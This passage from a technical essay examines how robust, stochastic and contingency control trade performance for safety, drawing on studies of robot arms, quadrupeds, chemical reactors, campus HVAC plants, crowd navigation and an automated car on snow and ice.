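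*AffordSim* (2026), which describes a system for generating training data for robot arms, tests the effect of varying an object's position in that data over windows of different sizes. The real arm had to pick up a banana placed somewhere in a 10 cm window and put it on a plate. The table adds up the results of four learned controllers, with ten trials each. A fifth controller never succeeded.

| Training window | Demonstrations | Successes in 40 trials | Best controller's successes in 10 |
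|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 12 | 5 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 11 | 4 |

Success rose until the training window was twice as wide as the test window, then leveled off. The drop at 30 cm amounts to a single trial, so it isn't evidence that wide ranges reduce success. The number of demonstrations grew with the area of the window, which kept their density constant. Controllers trained on wider windows therefore got more demonstrations overall, though no more inside the test window, and this extra training may account for part of the gain.

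In this test, a camera shows where the banana lies, so the controller can choose a different movement for each position. It doesn't have to compromise as a controller does between heavy and light robots. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also varied mostly visible features, including lighting, backgrounds, table height and camera position. Randomizing camera position and table height brought the largest gains, and real-world success was highest when the researchers randomized all the features together.

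Changing the scene at every frame worked better than changing it once per episode, improving real-world success by roughly 3% to 8% for backgrounds and camera positions. Abrupt changes in mass and friction often hurt policies in the MuJoCo suite, but a new background, like new lighting on a drone course, doesn't change the correct movement.

These two arm studies count successes but don't time them, so an arm that paused over each object would score as well as a quick one. To measure the slowness, researchers would have to vary a hidden property, such as the object's mass or the gripper's friction, and time successful grasps on the real arm. Ten trials per setting would probably be too few, because if the true success rates were 40% and 60%, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

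### Inferring the physics from recent motion

A policy with memory can use recent movements to estimate what the robot is carrying or walking on. For example, if a leg rises more slowly than expected after a given push, the torso is probably heavy. In the friction example, knowing the floor's friction raised the average speed from zero to 1.5 m/s over the widest range of friction. But a robot can't learn about the floor while standing still, so it has to risk a careful step before it can adapt.

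The humanoid results suggest that memory alone doesn't remove the loss. TOCABI's policies contained a recurrent network that summarized past measurements in 24 numbers. The network was also trained to reconstruct quantities the real robot couldn't measure, such as its true speed. The error still rose when the ranges became too wide. The experiment didn't test policies without memory, so memory may still have reduced the loss.

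In Barkour, giving the imitating network a longer history raised its score in simulation. The longer history could help the network recognize an obstacle as well as estimate the physics, and the test didn't separate the two effects. The drone experiments with memory also gave mixed results.

*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) trained policies that receive information about the dynamics, while using a gradient-based search to adapt the randomization distribution. The goal was a distribution wide enough to include conditions like those of the target robot but narrow enough for a network of limited size to handle. This improved the policies' initial and final performance in the target environment.

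Training policies with and without memory for the same robot at several range widths, then testing each on hardware, would show whether memory reduces the loss and by how much. If memory works as intended, the policies with it should lose less speed as the ranges widen than those without it.

### More accurate simulators

Measuring the robot more accurately can narrow the ranges used for randomization. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics and motor behavior first, then randomizing only the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that training on implausible combinations of parameters can make a policy learn the wrong behavior. The quadruped in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, for example, had a known delay of under 4 milliseconds, so the designers could have left long delays out of its training.

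Zhang and colleagues randomized joint friction on Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 because its ankle linkage tended to stick. They then compared the policy in simulation and on the robot. At a command of 1.2 m/s, the steady error in speed was 0.03 m/s in simulation and 0.06 m/s on hardware. At 2 m/s, the errors were 0.13 and 0.20 m/s. The differences were similarly small for most commands but tended to grow in the most aggressive turns. The policy transferred well, but it wasn't compared with one trained on a less accurate simulator or with wider randomization ranges, so the results don't show how much speed the added accuracy saved.

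More accurate parameters also don't help if the simulator lacks the relevant physics. Cha and colleagues trained walking policies for TOCABI without joint springs, then added springs to the simulated joints. The three policies trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.42 m/s without the springs. With the springs, two collapsed and the third made no forward progress. The policies trained with state-dependent torque disturbances slowed from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s but kept walking. Adjusting the simulator's masses and damping, however accurately measured, wouldn't have reproduced the springs' effect.

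### A fast policy with a recovery policy

A robot can also be controlled cautiously only when it is in danger. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Unitree Go1 quadruped with two trained policies, one for running quickly to a goal and another for braking or steering away from obstacles. A separate network estimates whether the fast policy will reach the goal without a collision, using the robot's speed, the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. If the estimate crosses a safety threshold, a search finds a velocity that moves the robot towards the goal while keeping the predicted risk acceptable. The recovery policy follows that velocity until the fast policy can safely resume.

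In simulation, He and colleagues placed eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, much more densely than in most of the training. They ran 10,000 episodes for each of three training runs. The table includes a single policy trained to limit collisions and versions with half the reward for agility. Speeds are averages over successful episodes.

| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Speed (m/s) |
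|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| Fast policy, half agility reward | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 |
| Fast and recovery policies | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| Fast and recovery policies, half agility reward | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 |
| Single constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |
| Single constrained policy, half agility reward | 49.1% | 7.4% | 43.5% | 1.12 |

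Adding the recovery policy reduced collisions by 16 percentage points and speed by 13%. He and colleagues describe the loss of agility as minor, but timeouts, in which the robot didn't arrive in time, rose by 14 points. Most of the avoided collisions evidently became timeouts, and success rose by less than 2 points, well within the variation between training runs.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much damage a collision does. Suppose the value of a successful run is proportional to its speed, with a run at 2.39 m/s worth 1 and a timeout worth nothing. The fast policy then averages 0.773 minus 21.7% of the loss from a collision, and the recovery policy averages 0.688 minus 5.7% of that loss. The recovery policy is better if the loss from a collision is more than about half the value of a fast run, which seems likely for most robots that work near people or furniture.

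Using the pair also worked better than slowing the robot everywhere. Halving the agility reward slowed the fast policy to almost the same speed as the pair, but it still collided nearly three times as often. It reached the goal slightly more often than the pair because it rarely timed out. The single constrained policy was a third slower than the pair and collided more often. Halving its agility reward raised timeouts from 13.5% to 43.5% and lowered the collision rate by less than 2 percentage points.

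The balance between speed and safety also depended on how He and colleagues trained the risk network. When they used an abrupt collision signal instead of a smoothed one, the robot ran at 2.27 m/s with the pair of policies, only 5% slower than with the fast policy alone, and timed out in about 4% of episodes. But it collided in 14.7% of episodes, so it lost most of the added protection. Changing the threshold for switching policies by a factor of 100 had little effect on speed or collisions.

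The real Go1 ran in a narrow corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor playground, with ten trials per controller at each site. The fast policy paired with the recovery policy succeeded in 9 or 10 trials at every site and had the fewest collisions. The fast policy alone was quicker but collided more often, and the constrained policy was slower than the pair. The pair's high success rate suggests that the 15% timeout rate in simulation was partly due to the crowded test area, since the recovery policy is needed less often where obstacles are sparse.

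The protection still depends on what the risk network learned in simulation. The network predicts collisions from speed and distance, so it could trigger the recovery policy too late to stop the robot on a floor much more slippery than any in its training.

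## Simulated process plants under robust predictive control

Many chemical plants earn most when they run at their temperature or pressure limits. A hotter reactor finishes each batch sooner, but too much heat can spoil the product or make the reaction run away. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulated a polymerization reactor, which joins small molecules into long chains. When the objective was economic, the best temperature stayed at its upper limit for most of the batch.

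When a plant is most profitable at its temperature limit, ordinary model predictive control (MPC) plans to run exactly at that limit, so the plant exceeds it whenever the temperature rises above the model's prediction. Robust MPC plans to stay below the limit by a margin called the back-off. The plant gives up the profit from running those last few degrees hotter in every hour of operation, including the hours when the model is right.

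### What a margin costs

Suppose a reactor's temperature limit is 100 degrees and each extra degree raises profit by 10 an hour. The actual temperature is normally distributed around the planned one with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A controller that plans for 100 degrees exceeds the limit half the time. To stay below the limit 95% of the time, it must plan for a temperature 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 degrees lower, and this back-off costs 33 an hour. If the engineer instead assumes that deviations can reach 6 degrees and allows no violations, the back-off is 6 degrees and costs 60 an hour.

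The extra 27 an hour reduces the time above the limit from 5% to about 0.13%, or from 438 hours a year to 12. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the damage done by an hour above the limit. If that damage is L, the best margin m minimizes

10m + L × probability that the deviation exceeds m.

The 3.3-degree margin is best when L is about 190, and the 6-degree margin is best when L is about 4,500. At L = 1,000, the best margin is 4.9 degrees, with a total expected cost of 56 an hour, compared with 83 for the 3.3-degree margin and 61 for the 6-degree margin. An engineer who picks a margin therefore assigns a cost to violations, perhaps without noticing.

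A steadier process needs less back-off. If a better controller halves the standard deviation, the 95% margin shrinks to about 1.6 degrees and the plant earns roughly 144,000 more in a year of continuous operation. The margin can also vary over time. *Real-time feasibility of nonlinear model predictive control for semi-batch reactors* describes a method that tightens the limits along the planning horizon to anticipate violations.

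Many methods for assessing a controller's economic performance need operating records, which don't exist until the controller has run. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise*, instead calculate from the model how noise would spread through the plant, so engineers can choose the back-off before the controller runs.

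They also simulated a reactor under two controllers that ignore uncertainty. Economic MPC minimizes operating cost directly, while tracking MPC holds the plant at its most economical steady state. In the nominal condition, economic MPC performs at least as well as tracking MPC if its planning horizon is long enough. With noise, its average cost was 1.0% higher than tracking MPC's under one cost function and 1.4% lower under another. Economic MPC can therefore lose its nominal advantage under ordinary noise.

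### Min-max, tube and multi-stage planning

The necessary margin depends on whether the controller accounts for its own future corrections. Suppose a reactor must stay between 88 and 92 degrees and works faster when hotter. Every hour, a disturbance raises or lowers its temperature by up to 0.5 degrees, and the change persists until the controller corrects it.

Open-loop min-max MPC, one of the earliest robust methods, looks for a single sequence of inputs that respects the limits under every possible disturbance and performs best in the worst case. After four hours, the disturbances in the example could shift the temperature by up to 2 degrees in either direction. That range only just fits between the limits, so the plan must aim for exactly 90. After five hours, the range is 5 degrees wide, and no plan can keep it within the limits. Extra cooling would protect the reactor in the hottest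 case but take it below 88 in the coldest, and a fixed sequence has to work for both.

Such a plan is too cautious because it doesn't account for the controller measuring the temperature every hour and responding. Replanning after each step recovers part of the loss. But a slow reactor has to start cooling early to reach the 90 degrees required four hours ahead, so it may still run cooler than necessary.

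If the plan includes a full correction after every measurement, the deviation never exceeds 0.5 degrees and the reactor can run at 91.5 degrees. The best response to every possible measurement is usually too hard to compute, so practical methods simplify the problem.

Tube MPC fixes the form of the response in advance. It plans one path using the nominal model and then corrects the planned input according to a rule such as

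input = planned input + K × (measured state − planned state).

Before operation, engineers calculate how far the plant can stray from the path under this rule. This region around the path is called the tube, and the controller tightens every limit by the tube's width. If the rule removes half of each deviation per hour, the largest possible deviation settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 degree, and the plan can hold 91 degrees.

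Errors in the model's parameters are harder for a tube to handle than outside disturbances, because their effect depends on what the plant is doing. For example, a 30% error in the heat of reaction matters much more when the reaction is fast. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) warn in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* that robust MPC can be quite conservative under such errors. A tube of constant width must be wide enough for the worst operating point, although some newer methods let the width change along the path.

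Multi-stage MPC uses a tree of scenarios instead of a fixed correction rule. In the example, the tree could branch after the first hour into disturbances of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 degrees, with separate inputs for each branch. The inputs before the branch point must be the same in every scenario, because they are chosen before the disturbance is known. Every branch can then return to 91.5 degrees, the highest temperature the limits allow here.

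The multi-stage method usually minimizes a weighted average of the objective function across scenarios while respecting the limits in all of them. This averaging makes it closer to domain randomization than to max-min optimization, although it adds hard limits.

The main difficulty is the size of the problem, which grows exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of uncertainties (Lucia and Engell, *Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Batch Bioreactor*). Nine branches at each of 20 steps would produce about 10¹⁹ scenarios. Engineers therefore often let the tree branch only at the first step and keep the uncertain values constant after that. This gives up the formal guarantee, but according to *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2022), the limits often hold in practice.

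### Reactors in series

The value of planned feedback is clearest in a simulation from *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (Heinlein, Subramanian and Lucia, 2024). It modeled one, three or five stirred tanks in series. Substances A and B react to form the product, while some of A turns into an unwanted side product. In each tank, the reaction rates and heats could differ from their nominal values by up to 30%. Temperatures had to stay between 20 and 80 °C, and the concentration of the side product had to stay below a set limit.

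The method starts from monotone systems, in which raising any state or uncertain parameter never lowers a later state. Two calculations then bound every outcome, one with all the uncertain values at their minimum and one with all at their maximum. By comparison, a scenario tree with three values for each of the 20 uncertain parameters in five tanks would need about 3.5 billion branches at the first step.

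The tanks aren't monotone, because a hotter tank uses up reactant A faster. Heinlein and colleagues therefore separated the rising and falling effects in the equations and bounded each one. The resulting bounds are safe but can be wider than the true range.

At each future hour, the possible states form a box. Without planned feedback, one input has to work for every state in the box. To add feedback, the controller cuts the box into pieces and plans a separate input for each piece. It then draws a new box around all the outcomes and repeats the process. This keeps the number of pieces from multiplying, but the new box may include states the plant can't reach.

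The table gives average cost over 50 random scenarios, as a percentage of the cost for an MPC controller given the true reaction rates and heats. Computing times are averages per control step.

| Reactors | Pieces per box | Cost without feedback | Cost with feedback | Time without feedback | Time with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 149% | 129% | 1.7 s | 36.4 s |
| 3 | 16 | 161% | 114% | 16.4 s | 111.5 s |
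| 5 | 4 | 142% | 122% | 42.8 s | 72.4 s |

Planned feedback removed 41% of the excess cost for one reactor, 77% for three and 48% for five. The slowest calculation took less than two minutes of the hour available for each step. The number of pieces and the variables used to cut the box both changed with the number of reactors, so the results don't show how the benefit depends on plant size.

Some of the improvement may also come from a milder objective. The controller without feedback minimized the combined cost at the two extreme corners of each box, while the one with feedback also counted the corners of the smaller pieces, many of which represent less extreme conditions.

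The reference controller is harder to match than ordinary MPC because it received the true reaction rates and heats in every scenario, which no real controller would have. Ordinary MPC would plan with the nominal values and would usually do worse than the reference, unless it lowered its cost by breaking a limit. For example, if ordinary MPC's cost were 110% of the reference, a robust controller's cost at 129% would be only 17% higher than ordinary MPC's.

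The published percentages therefore combine the loss from caution with the loss from not knowing the plant. Measuring C would require running the robust controllers with every parameter at its nominal value. Ordinary MPC would then also have full knowledge of the plant, so the two comparisons would be the same.

The cost in the table is mainly a sum of squared distances from a target operating point, plus penalties for unused feed and abrupt changes, rather than an amount of money. If every distance grew by 22%, the cost would rise by 49%, so the percentage loss of product may be much smaller than the percentage increase in cost.

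Heinlein and colleagues ran ordinary MPC in a separate simulation of five reactors, with all the reaction rates and heats at their largest values. Ordinary MPC broke the temperature limits, while both robust controllers stayed within them. One run under extreme conditions can't show how often ordinary MPC would fail in the 50 random scenarios. The study used no data from a real plant.

### Polymerization batches

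Subramanian and colleagues compared tube and multi-stage MPC on a model of a polymerization process supplied by the chemical company BASF. The controllers had to produce a set amount of polymer as quickly as possible while keeping the reactor between 88 and 92 °C for quality. For safety, the reactor's adiabatic temperature, roughly the temperature it would reach if cooling failed, could not exceed 109 °C. The reaction rate and heat were uncertain by 30%, and small random disturbances affected all the quantities in the model.

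Lucia, Andersson and colleagues (2014) used the same process in *Handling uncertainty in economic nonlinear model predictive control*. Subramanian and colleagues report that this earlier work kept the plant within its limits across the uncertainty range with a scenario tree of only the extreme and nominal values.

A tree covering all ten uncertainties would need 59,049 scenarios even if it branched only once, so the multi-stage controller covered only three uncertainties, with 27 scenarios. Subramanian and colleagues also tested their own combination of the two methods. It uses a tree of nine scenarios to account for uncertainty in the reaction rate and heat, and a second controller to follow the resulting plan and correct for the small disturbances. The plan keeps temperatures between 88.3 and 91.7 °C to leave room for these corrections.

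The table gives the results for 100 simulated batches, spread evenly over the possible reaction rates and heats.

| Method | Average batch time | Batches breaking the safety limit | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage | 2.1 h | 0 | 3.07 s |
| Tube | 3.1 h | 14 | 0.07 s |
| Combined | 1.96 h | 0 | 0.98 s |

Tube MPC took 58% longer than the combined method and still broke the safety limit in 14 batches. The extra hour can't have been necessary for safety, since the other two methods were both faster and safer. Tube MPC plans around a single nominal path, but the reaction parameters were so uncertain that the actual batch could follow a very different one. Subramanian and colleagues found the tube controller very difficult to tune and gave it much stricter margins, which lengthened the batches without making all of them safe.

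The multi-stage and combined methods differ by much less, about 7%. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this difference to small oscillations in the multi-stage controller's inputs, caused by the disturbances it ignored.

This comparison doesn't include ordinary MPC, so it gives neither C nor the number of violations that robust control prevented. Indirect evidence suggests that ordinary MPC would have had trouble. The reactor violated its temperature limits when the multi-stage controller ignored all the small disturbances, and ordinary MPC would ignore those as well as the much larger errors in reaction rate and heat.

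A more recent polymerization study, *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026), compares predictive control with PID, the standard industrial method, which reacts to measured errors without planning ahead. Predictive control finished its batches in 3.81 to 3.89 hours, depending on the scenario, while PID took 4.07 to 5.56 hours. The constraint satisfaction rate was 89.7% to 99.6% for predictive control, but for PID it fell from 71.7% in the nominal scenario to 16.5% in the worst one, where the temperature deviated by up to 51 degrees.

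Predictive control improved both speed and safety here, although PID kept the pressure steadier in the nominal scenario. This result shows the benefit of planning with a model, not how much performance is lost by making the plan robust. A plant that replaces PID with robust MPC could improve on every measure and still earn less than it would with ordinary MPC.

### Learning while the plant runs

Measurements during operation can reduce the uncertainty that makes margins necessary. Suppose each kilogram of feed raises a reactor's temperature by between 0.7 and 1.3 degrees, and other disturbances add or subtract at most 1 degree. If 10 kg of feed raises the temperature by 11 degrees, each kilogram must contribute between 1.0 and 1.2 degrees, a range one third as wide as the original. Köhler and colleagues repeat this kind of calculation at every step and adjust the tube to the remaining range.

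In *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control*, Degner, Soloperto and colleagues (2024) use measurements to update the parameter estimates with which their controller maximizes yield, but they keep its margins wide enough for the full original range of parameters. They caution that optimizing the worst-case cost can make operation conservative, so they apply worst-case reasoning only to the limits.

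The controller was tested on a simulated reactor with two uncertain reaction parameters. After learning began, the average yield rose and came close to that of a controller given the true values. The controller also caught up when the parameters drifted over 3,000 steps. A controller that never updated its estimates did significantly worse.

The uncertainty in this test was at most 1.5% on either side of the nominal values, compared with 30% in the other reactor studies. With a wider range, the margins would probably reduce performance more, and better estimates alone wouldn't shrink them. A plant with large but constant errors might therefore gain more from the method of Köhler and colleagues.

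### A campus heating and cooling plant

In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Central HVAC Plants*, Kumar, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of back-off in dollars. They simulated a plant that supplies a university campus with hot and chilled water and stores some of each in tanks. Every hour, the controller plans a week ahead, using forecasts of demand and electricity prices. The electricity bill includes a monthly charge for peak demand, so even one hour of high electricity use can be expensive.

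Ordinary MPC plans for the most likely forecast. Its back-off is a reserve at the top and bottom of each tank, given as a share of the tank's capacity. Kumar and colleagues ran 200 simulated years for each controller, with demand and prices based on historical data.

| Reserve at each end of the tank | Yearly plant cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5.77 million |
| 5% | $5.23 million |
| 8% | $4.74 million |
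| 10% | $4.64 million |
| 13% | $4.79 million |
| 15% | $5.40 million |
| 20% | $6.13 million |

Without a reserve, forecast errors frequently left a tank empty or overfull, and the last-minute corrections raised the peak charge. A reserve of up to 10% lowered the total cost by preventing many of these problems. Increasing the reserve further cost more in lost usable storage than it saved by preventing problems. Doubling the best reserve to be safe would cost 32% more than necessary, compared with 24% more for having no reserve.

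Stochastic MPC plans for 100 possible forecasts at once and minimizes their average cost. It doesn't need a fixed reserve, because a plan that suits many forecasts keeps some distance from the limits. It broke the storage limits less often than ordinary MPC with a 10% reserve. Its reported yearly cost was $4.29 million, but the separately listed cost items add up to $4.32 million. The saving over the best-tuned ordinary controller is 7.5% using the first total and 7.0% using the second.

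With perfect forecasts, the plant would have cost $4.23 million to run. As a percentage of that figure, the measure used in the reactor study, ordinary MPC cost 110% with the best reserve and 136% with none, while stochastic MPC cost 101% or 102%. Nearly all of ordinary MPC's excess cost came from handling forecast errors badly rather than from the lack of perfect forecasts.

Demand forecasts are slightly wrong almost every hour, so the nominal loss hardly matters here, as with the racing drones. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure it. Stochastic MPC protects only against the kinds of errors in its sample. A controller that had to withstand every extreme demand would need larger reserves and might well cost more than the best-tuned ordinary controller.

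Several of the researchers worked for Johnson Controls, which makes building control systems, and another declared a financial interest in the company. But they made the comparison fairly favorable to ordinary MPC by trying seven reserves and using the cheapest as the baseline.

### Energy and comfort in buildings

A room that is half a degree too cold for an hour does little harm, so building operators can accept violations of temperature limits that would be dangerous in a reactor. Researchers often measure discomfort in Kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by the number of hours spent there. Two hours at 1 degree too cold and four hours at half a degree too cold both count as 2 Kelvin-hours.

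*A data-driven robust optimization approach to scenario-based stochastic model predictive control* (2018) compares the monthly energy use of several controllers managing the temperature of a building called Toboggan Lodge in 2017. Conventional robust MPC used the most energy. Its uncertainty set was a box, so it prepared for the largest errors in every quantity at once. A robust controller with an uncertainty set fitted to data used the least energy and kept the room closest to its comfort limit. It also had a higher probability of violations in April and May, so part of the saving may have come from weaker protection.

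Planned feedback can save energy in buildings too. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) cites a robust controller that used up to 8.8% less energy than conventional robust MPC. That controller planned how to respond to disturbances and also used an uncertainty set built from weather forecasts, so the figure doesn't show how much each change saved.

*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) cites a stochastic controller that improved constraint satisfaction by up to 90% and saved 8% of energy. If both gains were measured against the same controller, that controller's trade-off between comfort and energy was not optimal. Removing such an inefficiency can save energy without reducing comfort, but any further saving requires accepting more constraint violations.

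Most controllers set this trade-off indirectly. They let the predicted temperature leave the comfort range but add a penalty to the objective when it does, and the operator adjusts the penalty until the result seems acceptable. The 2026 work instead lets the user specify a budget of Kelvin-hours, and tests this method in simulation and a field demonstration.

Setting a budget for comfort violations makes it easier to see how much energy protection uses. Suppose a building needs 100 kWh a day with no violations allowed, 94 kWh with a budget of 2 Kelvin-hours and 90 kWh with a budget of 6. The first 2 Kelvin-hours save 3 kWh each, and the next 4 save only 1 kWh each. An owner who values a Kelvin-hour of comfort at 2 kWh should choose the budget of 2. As on Xu and Mannor's curve, the last bit of protection requires the largest sacrifice.

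Measuring these savings in a real building takes time because the weather varies from day to day. Researchers would have to alternate between budgets over many comparable days, or run them side by side in similar rooms. Larger effects are easier to detect, and *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* cites a real-world application in which a predictive controller, developed from two days of operating data, used 18% less energy than an industrial control method. As in the polymerization study's comparison with PID, that saving comes from better planning, so a trial of robustness would need ordinary predictive control as its baseline.

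## Driving and navigation experiments under robust planning

People near a car or delivery robot slow down, step aside or speed up in response to it, whereas the weather doesn't respond to a building's controller. A planner that ignores these responses will prepare for collisions that other people would have prevented, and it can lose far more performance than uncertainty about the physics would explain.

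### How a robot freezes in a crowd

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes an extreme case, the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Many planners predict each person's motion separately, assuming a constant velocity with random changes. The uncertainty about a person's position grows with every predicted step because no new measurement corrects it. Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a hall 6 metres wide, 3 metres apart and each 1.5 metres from a wall. The planner's uncertainty about their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and the planner avoids the 95% range for each person's position. Each range extends 0.6 metres to either side after one second and 1.5 metres after 2.6 seconds, when the two ranges touch each other and both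 walls. If the robot would meet the pair in four seconds, the planner finds no free path, although both people will probably walk straight on and leave plenty of room between them.

Better prediction helps with this kind of freezing. A planner that takes new measurements several times a second can also hold its predicted uncertainty at the level it has right after a measurement, which would keep the middle of the hall open.

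However, Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction doesn't solve the problem. If the planner is given everyone's exact future path, it scores a robot path only by its length and by how close it comes to those fixed paths. Each additional person occupies more of the space, so the best robot path can never get better and may get worse. Uncertainty about where people will walk makes even more of the space look occupied. If people walk shoulder to shoulder, the planner has to send the robot around the whole row, even with perfect prediction.

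People get through such crowds because others make room for them. The "perfect" forecast omits this because it treats every path as fixed, whatever the robot does. On this diagnosis, the planner mainly lacks a model of how people would respond to the robot, and predicting each person's path separately, however precisely, can't replace that model.

### A cafeteria at lunchtime

Trautman's planner starts from separate predictions for the robot and each person. For every pair and every time step, it multiplies the probability of a combination of paths by

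1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that people normally pass each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they overlap. The planner samples many combinations of paths, picks the most probable one and steers the robot along its own path in that combination. The plan can therefore use a gap that hasn't opened yet. If someone fails to make way, new measurements outweigh the assumption and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people always yield to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive.

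The robot made 488 runs across 6 metres of a Caltech dining hall, at a top speed of 0.3 m/s, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre. Trautman watched each run and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. Runs stopped this way count as unsafe.

Crowds were less dense on average in the cooperative planners' runs. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each planner's unsafe rate at each density by how often that density occurred in the noncooperative planner's runs.

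| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The noncooperative planner was unsafe 3.3 times as often as the better cooperative one, or twice as often after the correction. Worst-case bounds can't explain its failures, because it planned around each person's single most probable path and ignored the uncertainty. It often sent the robot creeping along the walls to avoid people, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. The cooperative planner with one goal per person used cruder individual predictions, yet was stopped less often than the noncooperative one. That supports the diagnosis, although the person who decided when to stop the robot had also designed the planners.

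Even the better cooperative planner was unsafe in all five of its runs in the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre. Human operators drove the same robot by remote control in 85 runs without needing a stop.

Trautman also tested a reactive planner, which came closest to freezing. It drove in a straight line and adjusted only its speed, stopping when every speed had a predicted collision probability above 30%. It could not make progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre, but a planner that can't steer would have trouble in a crowd however cautious it was. The reactive robot also stood still when blocked, while the cooperative robot kept turning in search of a route. Trautman thinks this turning made the cooperative robot's intentions easier to read, so people may have responded to the turning as well as to the robot's chosen path.

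Travel times are a poor measure of the loss here. The noncooperative planner was reasonably fast in the runs it completed, but most of those were runs in which the crowd happened to leave an opening.

### Later work on freezing

Both explanations have lasted. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing to overly conservative predictions and to the lack of a model of cooperation.

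In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict pedestrians' paths, mark the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steer the robot around it, with a learned policy handling collision avoidance. In challenging scenarios, they report over 80% less freezing and up to 50% more success than earlier methods. A robot can therefore avoid much freezing by changing course early, without counting on people to make room, at least where it has a way around them, which it wouldn't have if a crowd filled the whole width of a corridor.

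It is hard to say at what density either approach stops working. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot at densities beyond its training. Trautman's results changed so much with density that a success rate reported without the crowd density means little.

### Three ways to plan for an emergency

On roads, the choice is usually between robust, stochastic and contingency MPC. Suppose a car approaches a bend with a radius of 12 metres. The highest speed at which the tires can hold the car on its path is

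v = √(μ × g × radius),

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. On snow with μ = 0.25 the limit is 5.4 m/s, and on ice with μ = 0.10 it is 3.4 m/s.

If the uncertainty set of robust MPC includes ice, the car takes the bend at 3.4 m/s every time, 37% slower than snow allows.

Stochastic MPC uses the probability of ice. If the controller is allowed up to a 5% probability of leaving the road and the probability of ice is 2%, it can ignore the ice. If it minimizes expected loss instead, its choice depends on how bad an accident would be. Taking a quarter-circle at the higher speed saves 2 seconds, so at a 2% probability of ice the car should slow down if leaving the road is worse than losing about 100 seconds, as nearly any accident is. But the probability is hard to know. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, note that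 friction along a road may not have a well-defined distribution, and that engineers may be uncomfortable assigning one to a child's behavior.

Their contingency MPC computes two plans at every step. The nominal plan follows the desired path on the expected surface. The contingency plan assumes the emergency, such as ice, and only has to keep the car safe, with no penalty for discomfort or for leaving the centre of the lane. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the car follows the desired path as closely as it can while still being able to respond safely to the emergency. After carrying out that action, it computes two new plans, so it never has to choose between them.

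This structure resembles a scenario tree that branches after one step, but the engineer chooses the emergencies and can group uncertainties that tend to occur together. Alsterda and colleagues consider ordinary robust MPC too cautious to be practical on public roads, because it prepares for all the extreme values at once.

At a merge, the differences are larger. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s with 100 metres of ramp left, and the driver behind the gap may either hold speed or close up. Robust MPC enters only if the gap is safe in both cases, and otherwise starts to slow down. Stochastic MPC enters if the probability of a collision is low enough. Contingency MPC heads for the gap while keeping enough ramp to stop. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², stopping takes 40 metres, so the car can hold its speed for 60 metres, or 3 seconds, while it observes the other driver.

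Contingency planning probably gains less speed over robust MPC in an icy bend. If ice may lie anywhere, the car must be able to finish the bend on ice from every point along it, which limits its speed almost as much as robust MPC would.

### A real car on snow and ice

Alsterda and colleagues compared their controller with ordinary MPC on an automated Volkswagen GTI making a left turn. Both controlled only the steering, and the speed was preset (5 m/s on snow).

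On snow, ordinary MPC stayed close to the lane's centre. Contingency MPC went wide and then steered in early, which made the turn gentler. At 5 m/s, a car needs a turning radius of at least 25 metres on ice and about 10 metres on snow. No ice appeared, so the detour was unnecessary. The detour is a small example of C, measured in distance from the lane's centre instead of return.

When the road was polished ice, ordinary MPC followed the centreline, and the car slid through the road boundary and recovered only on the snow beyond. Once the car was on the ice, no steering could have kept it on the road. Contingency MPC took a slightly wider line on the approach in case there was ice, and the car drifted only 20 cm over the edge. The wider line was a small loss for avoiding most of the road departure, so at the same speed this controller would be worth using even if ice were rare.

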